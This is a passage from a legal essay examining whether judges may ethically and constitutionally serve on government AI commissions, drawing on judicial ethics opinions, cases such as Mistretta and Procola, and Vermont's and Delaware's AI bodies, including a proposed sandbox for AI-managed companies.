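Writing a protocol, a set of instructions for handling a type of case, falls between an issue and a matter. Ohio's committee told judges they could take part in joint work on domestic violence but could not endorse protocols that dictated how police, prosecutors and judges should behave. It feared that the endorsement would affect later rulings on bonds, motions and defences. The decision framework attached to a bail tool closely resembles such a protocol, since it recommends release terms for each score. Committees in Georgia and Washington took similar positions, although Missouri's allowed a judge to join a council that helped to develop protocols. Part of the objection was that outside groups should not tell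 judges how to decide. A court that writes its own framework avoids that problem, but its judges will still have endorsed terms that defendants may later contest.

AI bodies also propose legislation. South Carolina's committee told a family court judge not to join a group that would draft domestic violence bills. Gray considers a general ban on such work too broad, because the codes encourage judges to help revise the law. She would let judges propose repairs to unclear or inconsistent statutes but not new crimes or heavier penalties. On her view, a judge could recommend clarifying whether an existing right to notice covers automated decisions, but not creating an offence of making fake images with AI.

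Frequent recusal can be a reason to refuse a seat even if the judge is confident of being fair. A Texas committee advised a judge not to join the council of a centre for abused children partly because its members testified in court, so the judge would have had to withdraw often. Voting for a bail tool could lead to far more recusals, because the tool may score most of the defendants a criminal judge sees. If the judge had to withdraw whenever a score came up, they could hardly do the job, and Rule 3.1 would forbid the seat. If they had to withdraw only when someone challenged the tool itself, the seat might be acceptable. The judge needs to know which recusal rule applies locally before accepting.

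### Why the other members matter

In two of California's examples, a mayor set up a gang task force and invited a judge to join. The main difference was who else belonged. One task force had police, prosecutors, defence lawyers, probation officers and community gang workers. The committee allowed the judge to join, noting also that the task force had no connection with the mayor's political ambitions. The other task force had the district attorney's office, police, schools, politicians and community leaders, but no defence lawyers. The committee told the judge not to join because their absence created an appearance of bias.

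The balance of an AI body's membership affects what a judge hears, as well as how the judge's participation looks. Judges usually hear each side answer the other, but a judge who spends a year in meetings with prosecutors hears many claims that nobody present has a reason to dispute. A government AI body could easily become unbalanced without anyone intending it, because agency heads want to use the software and company representatives want to sell it, while the people it scores have no trade association to represent them. A balanced body would need defence lawyers, benefits lawyers or others who represent those people. In guidance for domestic violence coalitions with judges among their members, the Iowa Supreme Court suggested that if the defence bar refuses a coalition's invitation, the coalition should at least send it the notices, agendas and minutes.

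Even a balanced body can include people who will later appear before the judge, which committees in Oregon and West Virginia objected to. On an AI body, those people could include expert witnesses and suppliers. Balance also doesn't help if the body votes to endorse a product, because the judge will still have taken a position on it.

The Alabama advice in the NCJFCJ digest is more permissive about suppliers. It allowed a judge to sit on the board of a company or agency that provided court-ordered services because it was the only provider, so the judge could not favor it over others. This reasoning does not apply well to AI, where suppliers compete. Even with a sole provider, the reasoning is weak, because a person ordered to use that provider may still have a complaint about it.

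### Retired judges

In California, retired judges who still hear cases on temporary assignment may join government bodies outside the permitted subjects, but they must protect public confidence in their impartiality. The California Judges Association's committee therefore told one such judge not to join a county task force created after an incident between a sheriff and a minority teenager. The task force's work included civilian review and community policing, which could create an appearance of partiality and touch on cases that might come before the judge. Such a judge could probably join a commission on school software, but a commission on police AI would raise the same problem as the task force.

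### Helping without a seat

A judge who must decline a seat can still advise the body. Arizona's committee told judges not to join a domestic violence task force that favoured the prosecution, but it saw nothing wrong with explaining the court system to such a group. South Carolina's committee suggested that the judiciary as a whole could comment on the proposals of a task force that no judge could join. Rule 3.2 permits this kind of advice on legal subjects. A judge could therefore tell an AI commission what notice a defendant must receive before a hearing and leave before the members discussed products, but must not discuss pending cases.

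The chief justice may also send someone else, as the Delaware statute allows. Rule 3.4 applies to judges, so a law professor who takes the seat does not have to satisfy it. Georgia's committee similarly allowed a chief magistrate to name a representative who was not a magistrate for a county's child abuse protocol.

A judge who accepts a seat also has to reconsider that decision if the body's role changes. Gray describes a Florida domestic violence council that began as a place to share information but later started monitoring court cases, and its chair complained to the chief judge about another judge's rulings. The Florida committee told the council's judicial member to leave. An AI body could change similarly. If a legislature gave a study commission the power to approve software, a judge who had joined to study the subject would have to ask the same questions again.

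### What the ethics opinions on AI cover

Michigan and West Virginia issued the first ethics opinions on judges and AI in 2023, and Gray (2024) summarises both. Both concern judges' own use of AI, and neither addresses service on an AI body. Michigan's committee advised that judges must understand the benefits and risks of the technology that they, their staff and the lawyers before them use. West Virginia's advised that a judge may use AI for research but should never use it to decide the outcome of a case, and called drafting an order with AI a grey area.

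Interim guidance from a team of state chief justices and court administrators has the same focus. NCSC's *AI & the courts* lists the Model Code rules that AI use might break, all from the part of the code on judicial duties. It does not list Rules 3.1, 3.2 or 3.4. Recent opinions on outside activity address other subjects. The California Supreme Court Committee on Judicial Ethics Opinions' *Participation in Inns of Court* (2025) encourages judges to join those legal associations, and the federal committee's February 2026 opinion, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Judges Have 'Limits' On Speaking About Legal Issues* (2026), covers public speech and civic engagement.

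The guidance on AI use still has some bearing on membership. A judge might argue that sitting on an AI body is a good way to gain the competence that Michigan's committee requires, though a training course would teach the same skills without giving the judge a vote. The NCSC guidance also warns that AI output may count as information from outside the case, which judges generally may not consider. The same rule could cover what a judge learned from a supplier's demonstration at a meeting of the AI body.

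### Whether the standard is too vague

The phrase "the administration of justice" can be criticized as too vague to decide a hard case, and the California Judges Association's committee largely concedes this. It found no precise definition in the code and noted that its own two earlier opinions on the phrase had offered only examples. It compared the result to Justice Potter Stewart's remark about hard-core pornography, that he knew it when he saw it.

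The results are uneven. Alabama's committee let a judge join a city committee on making the police more effective, which is hard to reconcile with the Massachusetts advice on community policing. Florida's committee once approved a judge's seat on a programme because it was "tangentially related" to the courts, and later refused one on a commission with a similar connection. Even Opinion 80 is not fully consistent. Besides the two mayors' task forces, it approves a judge's seat on the executive committee of a third gang task force, whose listed members include law enforcement and no defence lawyers.

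The California committee replies that a narrow definition would keep judges out of the work they are best suited to do. It also treats the phrase as a threshold, after which judges still have to consider membership, controversy and pending cases. It suggests that judges first ask why the body wants a judge. The work probably qualifies if the body wants someone with experience of bail hearings, but probably not if it wants a respected member of the community. Gray adds that many of the contradictions come from committees leaving out part of the analysis, which better reasoning could fix.

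This reply is convincing for bodies that deal mainly with courts. It is less convincing for a government-wide AI commission, because the reason for wanting a judge may differ for each item in its charter. Two careful ethics committees could disagree about welfare-fraud software, for example. But this vagueness causes a judge little trouble before an appointment, since most states have a committee that gives advice in advance. A judge who sends that committee the charter, the membership list and a description of the role will get a more reliable answer than one who asks only whether AI concerns the administration of justice.

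## When constitutions let judges make policy and later judge it

Ethics committees advise judges about their own conduct, while a court hearing a constitutional challenge decides whether the government could set up the arrangement at all. If it could not, a person affected by work done under it may be able to have that work set aside, however carefully the judge behaved. The leading cases concern prison sentences, organised crime, milk quotas, a packing shed, a railway and a bridge. None concerns AI, but in each case judges, or a body that included judges, were involved in government policy outside the courtroom.

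### The Sentencing Commission

In 1984 Congress created the United States Sentencing Commission because federal judges were giving very different sentences to similar offenders. The president appointed its seven voting members. At least three had to be federal judges, picked after he considered a list of six from the Judicial Conference. The commission wrote guidelines that turned facts about the crime and the offender into a range of months in prison. They worked much like the decision framework attached to a risk-assessment tool, except that judges had far less freedom to override them. A judge could depart from the range only because of a factor the commission had not adequately considered.

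John Mistretta pleaded guilty to conspiracy over a cocaine sale and received 18 months under the federal sentencing guidelines. He argued that Congress had handed over too much of its power and had drawn judges into political work. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments 8–1 in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), with Justice Harry Blackmun writing for the majority.

The majority readily accepted the amount of power Congress had delegated. Congress may let another body write rules if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to follow, and here it had listed the purposes of sentencing, seven factors about offences and eleven about offenders.

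Blackmun then concluded that putting the commission in the judicial branch did not give judges power that belonged elsewhere, mainly because the commission was not a court. Congress could revoke or amend any guideline, the president could remove members for good cause, and the commission had to invite public comment on its proposals. The judiciary also gained no power, since judges had always decided sentences case by case. He expressly left open whether Congress could give the same power to a court. A court AI committee that answers to a chief justice is much closer to being a court than the Sentencing Commission was. But Blackmun accepted that judges may manage the courts and write rules of procedure, which covers most of what such a committee does.

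The last issue was whether individual judges could serve on the Sentencing Commission. The Constitution bars members of Congress from holding other federal offices but has no similar clause for judges, and the first chief justice, John Jay, negotiated a treaty with England while in office. Blackmun also relied on a 1790s dispute in which Congress told federal courts to decide veterans' pension claims, subject to review by the secretary of war. Judges objected that a court could not do this, but some thought the same judges could do it as individual commissioners. Blackmun wrote that the Constitution does not forbid judges to wear two hats but "merely forbids them to wear both hats at the same time". On this reasoning, judges may serve on the Commission because they use administrative power there, not judicial power.

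The majority limited this permission. It read the statute as not letting the president force judges to serve, so it did not decide whether Congress could force them to. It also said that the final test for any outside assignment is whether it undermines the integrity of the judicial branch. Blackmun did not expect many recusals, because helping to write the guidelines would not stop a judge from ruling fairly on sentences, just as the Supreme Court can hear challenges to procedural rules it has issued.

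Public confidence worried the majority more. Recusing one judge with a conflict cannot remove the impression that the judiciary as a whole has taken sides. The political branches may not borrow the courts' reputation to "cloak their work in the neutral colors of judicial action". Blackmun admitted that this point was not easy to decide, but he settled it on the ground that the commission wrote rules only for a task that judges alone perform. It did not help Congress decide what should be a crime or the executive enforce the law.

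This reasoning fits a committee that writes rules for how judges use risk scores well, but not a government AI body that recommends how police should use facial recognition, because that is law enforcement. Such a body could still be lawful, but its defenders would need a different argument. A state court might also be stricter, since *Mistretta* was decided under the federal Constitution and each state's courts interpret their own state's constitution.

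Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, objected to the commission itself more than to the judges on it. In his view, only Congress can make law. Courts and executive agencies may fill in details, but only as part of deciding cases or carrying out the law, and the commission did neither. He also thought the commission was plainly making policy. Before the guidelines, 39 percent of people convicted of antitrust offences went to prison, for an average of 45 days. The new ranges for first offenders began at two to eight months. He called the commission "a sort of junior-varsity Congress" and predicted that Congress would create more of them for subjects it would rather avoid, such as the withdrawal of life support.

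Scalia saw no strict constitutional obstacle to a commission that only advised all three branches, because it would exercise no governmental power. His objection would not apply to a body that only studied AI and reported on it, but it would apply fully to one whose only function was to issue binding AI rules.

### The President's Commission on Organized Crime

In 1983 President Reagan set up a 19-member commission to study organised crime and recommend ways to fight it, which was further from the work of judges than what the Sentencing Commission did. Its chairman, Irving Kaufman, was an active judge on the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, and another member, Potter Stewart, was a retired Supreme Court justice. Congress let the commission subpoena witnesses and see evidence from wiretaps. Two men it subpoenaed argued that judges could not constitutionally belong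 to it.

The first, Lorenzo Scaduto, was serving 64 years for drug offences. A judge held him in contempt for refusing to answer the commission's questions. He took his case to the Eleventh Circuit while his appeal against his conviction was still before Kaufman's own court, though not before Kaufman. Fay and Johnson (1985), in *In Re Application of the President's Commission on Organized Crime*, agreed with his objection to judges serving on the commission. They reasoned that someone whose task is to improve law enforcement has to adopt the government's point of view, and that what a judge learned on the commission might influence later cases. Even if the judge could keep the two roles apart, the people in those cases might not believe it. They did not object to the commission's two members of Congress, because legislators do not have to be impartial.

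Paul Roney, the panel's third judge, disagreed. He wrote that the judges had joined the commission voluntarily, that it could only make recommendations, and that "the judges do not wear their robes in the Commission room". But Fay and Johnson disagreed with each other about the subpoena, so the outcome is easy to misreport.

| Judge | Did the judges' membership violate the Constitution? | Should the court enforce the subpoena? |
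|---|---|---|
| Fay | Yes | Yes |
| Johnson | Yes | No |
| Roney | No | Yes |

Scaduto therefore won the constitutional argument but lost the case. Fay thought that a court should undo no more than necessary, and he found nothing to suggest that Kaufman had personally decided whom to summon. Johnson replied that a commission acts as one body, so nobody can separate two members' influence from what it has already done. At the end of his dissent (copy in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *JGR/Organized Crime* folder), he rejected any guess about how much that influence mattered. His objection is hard to answer when a body votes in private. Still, Fay's view prevailed, and a defendant who proved that a judge should never have sat on an AI body could likewise fail to overturn that body's policy.

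Nicodemo Scarfo, whom court papers described as the head of a criminal organisation, fought his subpoena in New Jersey. The trial judge followed the Eleventh Circuit's constitutional ruling but, unlike that court, cancelled the subpoena. The Third Circuit reversed. In *President's Commission on Organized Crime Subpoena of Scarfo*, Weis (1986) first held that Scarfo had standing, which Darlene Collins lacked for part of her suit over New Mexico's bail tool. As a target of the investigation, he could challenge the commission's membership without showing that the two judges had anything to do with his subpoena.

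Weis then found that the judges' presence stopped neither the commission nor the courts from doing their jobs. Kaufman might seem biased in organised crime cases, but a litigant could ask him to withdraw, and another judge would take the case while Kaufman took a different one. Weis warned against confusing what is improper for a judge with what the Constitution forbids, and he refused to say whether Kaufman should have accepted the post. He also assumed that some outside work could go too far, for instance by seriously weakening a court's ability to function.

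The Third Circuit's argument depends on other judges being available. Weis noted that no active Supreme Court justice sat on the commission, so he did not have to consider a close vote with a justice missing. A small state's highest court has the same difficulty, although retired or lower-court judges can often fill in. His opinion also mentions that in September 1985 the Judicial Conference opposed a bill for a judicial panel to study whether the country needed federal product-liability legislation, because it considered that policy a matter for Congress. A panel of judges on AI liability would invite the same objection.

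Three years later, the Supreme Court did not say in *Mistretta* which appeals court was right. Like Weis's opinion, *Mistretta* relied on history and on the fact that the judges served voluntarily. But Blackmun was also persuaded by the fact that the Sentencing Commission dealt only with the work of judges, which could not have justified putting judges on a commission on organised crime.

### Justice Breyer and *Booker*

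Stephen Breyer was one of the original members of the U.S. Sentencing Commission, serving from 1985 to 1989, according to the commission's *Former Commissioner Information*, while he was a judge on the First Circuit. He was a Supreme Court justice by January 2005, when the Court decided in *United States v. Booker* whether the sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial.

According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the Court ruled twice by five votes to four. In the first ruling, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that judges could not raise a sentence under the mandatory guidelines based on facts that no jury had considered. Breyer dissented from that ruling and wrote the second majority opinion, which kept the guidelines but made them advisory. He had helped to write the guidelines, and without his vote the justices would have split four to four on what to do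 with them.

Whether Breyer should have sat in *Booker* depends partly on what one thinks the case was about. The commission had never decided how far the right to a jury extends, so he was not reviewing his own earlier decision. Nor did he simply protect the commission's work, since his opinion made the guidelines advisory, an approach a Senate committee had considered and rejected before the 1984 law passed. But he did decide whether his work would survive, and in what form. As an appeals judge in 1989, he thought he could apply the guidelines but suggested he might have to withdraw from a case that raised a serious legal challenge to them. *Booker* looks more like the second kind of case.

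Ronald Krotoszynski's *On the Danger of Wearing Two Hats* (William & Mary Law Review, 1997) criticised commissioners who sat as judges in direct challenges to the commission's work. After *Booker*, the Harvard professor Andrew Kaufman credited Breyer with taking the recusal question seriously. But Breyer had privately asked an academic expert for advice about it, and in a comment posted by Harvard Law School (2005), Kaufman asked whether a judge may do that. The code for lower federal judges restricts private communications about a pending case, and the parties cannot respond to advice they never see.

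### The European cases

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to an independent and impartial tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights considers whether a judge was actually biased and whether the facts gave someone a legitimate reason to fear bias. The Court looks at what happened in the particular case and does not require any particular separation of powers, so a country may combine advising and judging in one institution.

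Luxembourg's Council of State advised the government on draft laws and regulations, and its judicial committee heard disputes with the government. In 1987 the council gave its opinion on new milk-quota rules and on a law to apply them to earlier years. Procola, a dairy association, then challenged quotas that the agriculture minister had set under those rules. The judicial committee dismissed the case, and four of the five members who heard it had taken part in the council's advice. In *Procola v. Luxembourg* (1995), the European Court unanimously found a violation. It had no evidence that the four were biased, but held that Procola could reasonably fear they felt bound by the opinion they had already given.

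*McGonnell v. United Kingdom* (2000) came from Guernsey, an island whose senior judge, the Bailiff, also presided over its legislature. Richard McGonnell wanted permission to live in a converted packing shed on his land, but the island's development plan did not allow it. The Deputy Bailiff had presided over the legislature when it adopted the plan in 1990. By 1995 he was Bailiff, and he presided over the court that rejected McGonnell's appeal. Again the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation. It said that direct involvement in passing legislation or executive rules is likely to cast doubt on the impartiality of a judge who later decides whether to allow an exception to them. Presiding over the plan's adoption was enough to raise that doubt, even though five years had passed.

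The Dutch Council of State also combined advice with judging. In *Kleyn v. Netherlands* (2003), people and businesses along the planned Betuweroute freight railway challenged the ministers' decision on its route. The council had earlier advised on the bill that set the general procedure for planning such projects, and its advice had mentioned the railway. The Court found no violation, by twelve votes to five. It reasoned that the advice on the bill and the appeal over the route were not the same case or the same decision, and that mentioning the railway had not settled anything about its route. The Court added that it was less confident than the Dutch government that the council's arrangements would always produce an impartial tribunal.

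These cases differ mostly in how closely the later dispute matched the earlier work. In the milk-quota case, the same people advised on the rules and then judged quotas made under them. In another, one man presided over both the plan and the request for an exception to it. In the Dutch case, one institution did both jobs, but it advised on a general planning procedure and later judged a specific route. This suggests that a judge who advised a legislature to require testing of government software could later hear a dispute about one agency's purchase. A judge who voted for a rule recommending detention at a certain score would have much more trouble hearing a defendant who asked for an exception to it.

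The American approach is more relaxed. A judge who served on the Sentencing Commission could hear a request to depart from a guideline, which closely resembles McGonnell's request to depart from the plan. The results differ partly because Mistretta challenged the whole scheme, whereas McGonnell complained about one judge at one hearing. An arrangement can be lawful in general and still produce an unfair hearing, so the two approaches conflict less than their results suggest. The European cases do not bind American courts, but they are a better guide to which judge should hear a particular case.

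### Australia's incompatibility test

In *Wilson v. Minister for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Affairs* (1996), Australia's High Court considered the earlier stage, when a judge accepts the work. The dispute concerned a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia, which some Aboriginal women opposed because of the area's cultural importance. Before the minister could protect the area, he had to obtain a report on matters such as its significance and how protection would affect other people's interests. He chose Jane Mathews, a Federal Court judge, to write the report, and she agreed.

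By six votes to one, the High Court held that she could not do this while remaining a judge. Australian law already allowed judges to take on non-judicial work as individuals, provided that they consented and that the work was compatible with judging. Five of the justices set out the steps for deciding compatibility:

1. Is the work closely connected with the legislature or the executive? If not, there is no problem.
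2. If it is, must the judge be able to do it independently of the government's instructions, advice or wishes? If the law doesn't secure that independence, the work is incompatible.
3. If the judge is independent, does the work involve a discretion to be exercised on political grounds, meaning grounds that the law does not confine? If so, it is also incompatible.

The five judges thought that the report put Mathews in much the same position as a ministerial adviser. Nothing in the statute required her to work independently of the minister, and she would have had to weigh competing interests with no legal standard for doing so. They repeated the warning in *Mistretta* against borrowing the courts' reputation, but applied it to a judge who had only been asked to write a report. Justice Michael Kirby dissented and would have let her continue.

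The majority did not bar judges from every inquiry. A judge who leads a royal commission, a formal public investigation, may work closely with the government but finds facts and reports according to conscience, so the commission's terms of reference matter a good deal. An AI body that works openly and answers a legal question would have a better chance under this test than one that helps a minister choose among policies.

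### Four questions for an AI body

These rulings show what a judge needs to find out before joining an AI body, beyond what the ethics codes require. The courts were applying different constitutions, and their rulings do not form a single test.

Roney and Weis treated advising as safer than deciding. The European and Australian rulings are a reason not to rely on this too heavily, because the judges in *Procola* and *Wilson* had given or agreed to give only advice. A judge who contributes to a public report that legislators may ignore is less committed than one who gives an opinion on the wording of a rule that the government is about to adopt. A body that makes binding rules needs a clear legal basis and a subject close to the work of the courts.

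**Who controls the commission?** In *Mistretta*, the president could remove a judge from the commission but could not touch the judge's position or salary, so the majority saw little danger of pressure. Many state judges, unlike federal judges, lack life tenure, and a governor who appoints an AI commission may also have a say in whether a judge on it gets another term. Those judges have a greater need for protection from removal at will and for a rule that lets them publish dissents. Putting the court system in control of the commission avoids pressure from the governor but ties the court more closely to the commission's work.

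**How specific is its output?** Advice on an issue, as the ethics committees use the term, leaves most later disputes open, but a recommendation to buy a named product with set cut-off scores may settle the point that a defendant or a losing bidder later raises. Specific output can still be lawful, as with the sentencing guidelines, which gave ranges in months. But it brings the later case closer to the earlier decision, and that closeness was the main difference between the Guernsey and Dutch rulings.

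**Can the judge refuse to serve?** In the American cases, it helped the judges that they had agreed to serve, though in Australia consent was only a minimum condition. If a statute reserves a seat for a judge without saying which one, any judge can decline it. A statute that names the chief justice leaves less room to refuse, although US federal law has long put the chief justice on the board of the Smithsonian Institution, the national museum body. Even a judge who is formally free to refuse may find it hard to do so. Chief Justice Earl Warren at first refused to lead the investigation into President Kennedy's assassination, partly because nobody could foresee what litigation it would produce or which cases he would then have to step aside from, but President Johnson persuaded him.

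## Testing the rules on Delaware's and Vermont's AI bodies

Vermont and Delaware each give their chief justice a role on a state AI body, so the ethics and constitutional rules can be tested on actual seats. The Vermont General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* establishes the Vermont seat, and the Delaware Code establishes one Delaware seat. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create another and set up a trial program for companies managed by AI agents. These agents are software that makes decisions and acts without routine human supervision.

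| | Vermont council | Delaware AI Commission | Proposed Delaware sandbox committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court's seat | An expert whom the chief justice appoints | Chief justice or designee | Chief justice or designee |
| Voting members | 16 | 23 | 10 |
| Main work | Advice on the state's AI systems | Recommended guidelines and an inventory of generative AI | Admitting companies and exempting them from laws |
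| End date | 30 June 2030 | 17 July 2034 | 36 months after enactment |

Each state has its own judicial ethics code, which would govern a real case. The ABA's model rules give only a first approximation.

### Vermont's outside expert

Vermont's council advises the director of the state's Division of Artificial Intelligence, which reviews AI systems that the state government develops, uses or buys. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the division proposes a code of ethics, recommends laws, and checks an inventory of automated decision systems for any that affect people's constitutional or legal rights. The chief justice's appointee must be an expert in those rights. The other members include agency heads, the attorney general, the director of the American Civil Liberties Union of Vermont, and appointees of the state's medical society and teachers' union.

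The appointee does not have to be a judge. If the chief justice picks a law professor or a practising lawyer, neither Rule 3.4 nor the Australian test in *Wilson* applies, and the appointee will not hear cases about systems the council reviewed.

The statute lets the chief justice choose a sitting judge, though, and the council's work is now a poor fit for a judge. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires a report by 15 January 2027 on subjects far from the courts, including protections for people's brain data, the use of generative AI in regulated professions, and health insurers' use of AI in reviewing whether to cover treatment. Courts regularly hear disputes between patients and insurers, so a judge who helped to write the insurance proposals could expect to hear cases involving them.

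The same act postponed the council's repeal from 2027 to 2030. The council had reported to legislators on its own future in January 2025 (Vermont Council on Artificial Intelligence, *2025 Report on the Future of the AI Council*, 2025), and must now tell them of any reason to keep it beyond 2030. *Vermont AI Governance & 2025 Council Report Overview* (Combs and Raiche, 2025) dates the code of ethics and the inventory to 2022 and guidelines for deploying AI to 2023. In 2024 the work expanded beyond state government.

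A litigant would learn little about whom the chief justice had chosen from the Vermont Office of the Governor's page on the council. It lists one member, Philip Susmann, whose term ended in February 2025. *AI Council Update* (Davis and Raiche, 2025) gave legislators a fuller list that September. Xusana Davis, who directs the state's Office of Racial Equity, chaired the council at the time.

The remaining weakness is the authority the appointment carries. An agency defending its benefits software could tell a court that the chief justice's own expert had reviewed it. The statute also sets no term for the appointee and no rule on removal, so the appointee's independence from the chief justice is unclear. Legislators could fix most of this with a short amendment that excludes sitting judges and court employees, sets a fixed term, and states that the appointee does not speak for the courts. The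 state should also publish the appointee's name.

Vermont's council, which advises on AI outside the courts, has no judge. It loses some practical knowledge as a result, since its rights expert may never have run a hearing. But the state's judges can use that knowledge on the Vermont Judiciary's own AI committee, which advises on the courts' AI and includes the chief superior judge.

### Delaware's vote on general guidelines

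Delaware's commission recommends AI guidelines for executive, legislative and judicial agencies, and inventories their generative AI to identify high-risk uses. That is a good reason for the courts to have a seat on the commission. Without one, agency heads, legislators and people from universities and companies would recommend guidelines for the courts without anyone from the courts taking part.

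It is harder to say that the seat should go to a judge. Guidelines for court staff concern the administration of justice, but those for the Department of Transportation mostly don't. Judging by earlier ethics opinions, South Carolina's committee would probably let a judge join only the suitable part of the work, while Massachusetts's would tell the judge to refuse. A judge on Delaware's commission could not easily follow the South Carolina approach. The commission's three subcommittees cover AI training, AI models and the testing of AI-run companies, and none deals mainly with courts or legal rights.

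Delaware's membership is also less balanced than Vermont's. The attorney general and the heads of labour, health and homeland security have seats, but the public defender and representatives of people claiming benefits do not. The governor appoints one lawyer with expertise in constitutional rights. One question under Opinion 80 is whether all the stakeholders have a representative, so a judge would have reason to hesitate.

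The constitutional tests are easier for this seat to pass, at least in America. The commission only recommends, so Scalia's objection in *Mistretta* to a body that makes binding rules does not apply. A vote on a general guideline would also be about as loosely connected to a later dispute over one agency's software as the two decisions in *Kleyn* were to each other. The inventory is riskier because a judge who voted to leave an agency's welfare program off the list of high-risk uses would have taken a view of the program itself.

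An Australian court might still object, because the commission sits within the Department of Technology and Information and its members choose among policies with few legal standards to guide them. The High Court objected to a similar arrangement in *Wilson*.

Much depends on whom the chief justice sends. The Delaware AI Commission's *Subcommittees* page lists two people from the courts but does not identify which of them, if either, is the designee on the full commission. One is Kenneth Kelemen, who is not a judge. His entry places him at the Judicial Information Center, the courts' technology office, which he led for eight years, but Delaware Courts' *Ken Kelemen named Delaware State Court Administrator* (2026) reports that he became the courts' top administrator in April. The other is Travis Laster, a judge (vice chancellor) on the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's business disputes.

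An administrator such as Kelemen is the better choice for the full commission. He knows how the courts use software and will never have to rule on a guideline. He works for the judges who might review his choices, but that is a smaller problem than a judge ruling on a guideline he or she voted on. The legislature could require a non-judge designee, publish that person's name and add a seat for the public defender. If it wanted to keep a judge, it could create a subcommittee on courts and legal rights and let the judge vote only on that subcommittee's business.

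### How the sandbox began

In a regulatory sandbox, a government relaxes some rules so that businesses can test something new under supervision. In June 2025 a Delaware legislator introduced a resolution telling the state's AI commission to work with the secretary of state to design a sandbox for AI agents (BillTrack50, *DE HJR7*, 2025). The governor signed it on 23 July. That day, the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) announced that the sandbox's eventual overseers would include leaders from the judiciary.

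Officials had therefore promised the courts a role before they knew what the overseers would do. Two days later the commission approved the plan and chose corporate governance as the first subject. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told members that officials had "way more questions than any kind of answer", according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*.

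The commission then formed a sandbox subcommittee. Laster and Kelemen are both listed as members, along with legislators, a lawyer from the attorney general's office and people from universities and business. By December 2025 the secretary of state had a separate group working on the structure, and the subcommittee planned to turn its ideas into legislation, according to the Delaware AI Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Spotlight Delaware reported that the bill's principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in private practice.

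Laster's membership raises the question of how far a judge should go in helping with such a bill, though it does not show that he wrote or approved any clause. There are some strong arguments for his help. The draft would send disputes to his court, and judges who hear business cases know whether a new procedure will work. Rule 3.2 lets judges consult officials about the legal system.

The case is weaker for the bill's main purpose. Gray would let judges help repair unclear statutes, but creating a type of company managed by software and protecting its owner from liability is economic policy. Delaware also collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from companies, about a third of the state budget, according to Spotlight Delaware, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit to our state's revenues". A judge who helps design the company may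 appear to support the state's plan to raise revenue.

If the bill passes, Laster could still hear an ordinary dispute over an unpaid invoice. He would have more difficulty hearing a claim that the liability protection is invalid, because a party could compare him to the judges in *Procola*. Another vice chancellor could take such a case, so his subcommittee work creates a limited problem, smaller than the one the chief justice's proposed seat would create.

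### What the draft would have the chief justice do

The draft of 2 June 2026 would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage it, and a single owner, called its member, would have to keep enough money in it. An applicant must explain what it wants to test, what risks the test poses and which Delaware laws it wants to avoid. A committee would then normally have 30 days to approve or refuse the application.

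The committee would have ten voting members. The secretary of state would chair it, and the attorney general, the chief justice and the chair of the AI commission would each have a vote. The governor would appoint four members and the secretary of state two. Four legislators would sit without a vote.

The committee could exempt an approved company from laws, regulations or licensing requirements that the company listed in its application, but the agency that enforces a rule could veto an exemption from it. Criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply, and an AIC could not run a bank. Otherwise, the range of possible exemptions is very wide. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, and another member told Spotlight Delaware they could not foresee which exemptions companies would want.

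Deciding whether a start-up's testing plan is good enough has little to do with the administration of justice. It requires knowledge of the business and the software, and the programme mainly serves its applicants. The draft's neutral duties, such as recommending consistent legal definitions of AI, suit a judge better, but they are a small part of the job. The committee also has no seat for the customers and suppliers who would deal with these companies, although the attorney general may speak for consumers.

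### How one vote could return to court

The draft makes the Court of Chancery the exclusive forum for disputes over an AIC's authorised transactions. Parties can appeal from that court to the Delaware Supreme Court, where the chief justice sits, so a case about a company could reach a judge who had voted to admit that company.

Suppose the secretary of state sets the minimum capital at $100,000. The draft requires a company's assets to exceed its debts plus that minimum, and its cash to at least equal the minimum. A company with $250,000 in assets, including $120,000 in cash, and $130,000 in debts passes both tests, because its debts plus the minimum come to $230,000. If a supplier then shows that the AI agent left a $40,000 debt off the books, that sum rises to $270,000, and the company fails the asset test.

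That finding could cost the owner a lot, because under the draft a creditor may enforce the owner's duty to put in more money, and the owner loses part of its liability protection for what the company does while it is short of capital. But the applicant must already have given the committee proof that the company would have enough capital. A chief justice who voted to admit the company would have accepted that proof, and the supplier would be asking the chief justice's court to find that the company did not have enough. The two decisions concern different times, the application and the transaction, but a supplier would still have good reason to want another judge.

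Suspension appeals could bring the chief justice even closer to a future court case. The secretary of state, or someone acting for her, could suspend a company if there were reasonable grounds to believe it was breaking the law. The company could appeal to the committee, which she would chair. The chief justice would then vote on whether that company had misbehaved. A creditor or the attorney general could later ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the company over the same conduct. In ethics committees' terms, this would be a "matter", not just an "issue".

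Sending a designee would not fully solve the problem. Committee members would have to keep company records confidential, but designees could share them with the official they represent, so the chief justice could read a company's application without attending a meeting. A customer suing the company would have no right to the committee's copy under the state's public records law, but could ask the court to order the company to produce its records. The draft also does not stop the chief justice from designating a vice chancellor, who might then be the first judge to receive the dispute.

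### A judge on the committee and no appeal from it

Under the draft, nobody could use the state's Administrative Procedures Act to challenge a decision to admit or refuse a company, and the decision would not be "otherwise appealable". The committee's rules would also be exempt from review under that act. Delaware would remove the courts' usual check on officials while giving the head of the courts a vote alongside those officials. Members of the public could easily mistake that vote for court review. The majority in *Mistretta* worried about this kind of borrowed reputation, and admitting companies to a trial program, unlike sentencing, is a task for regulators.

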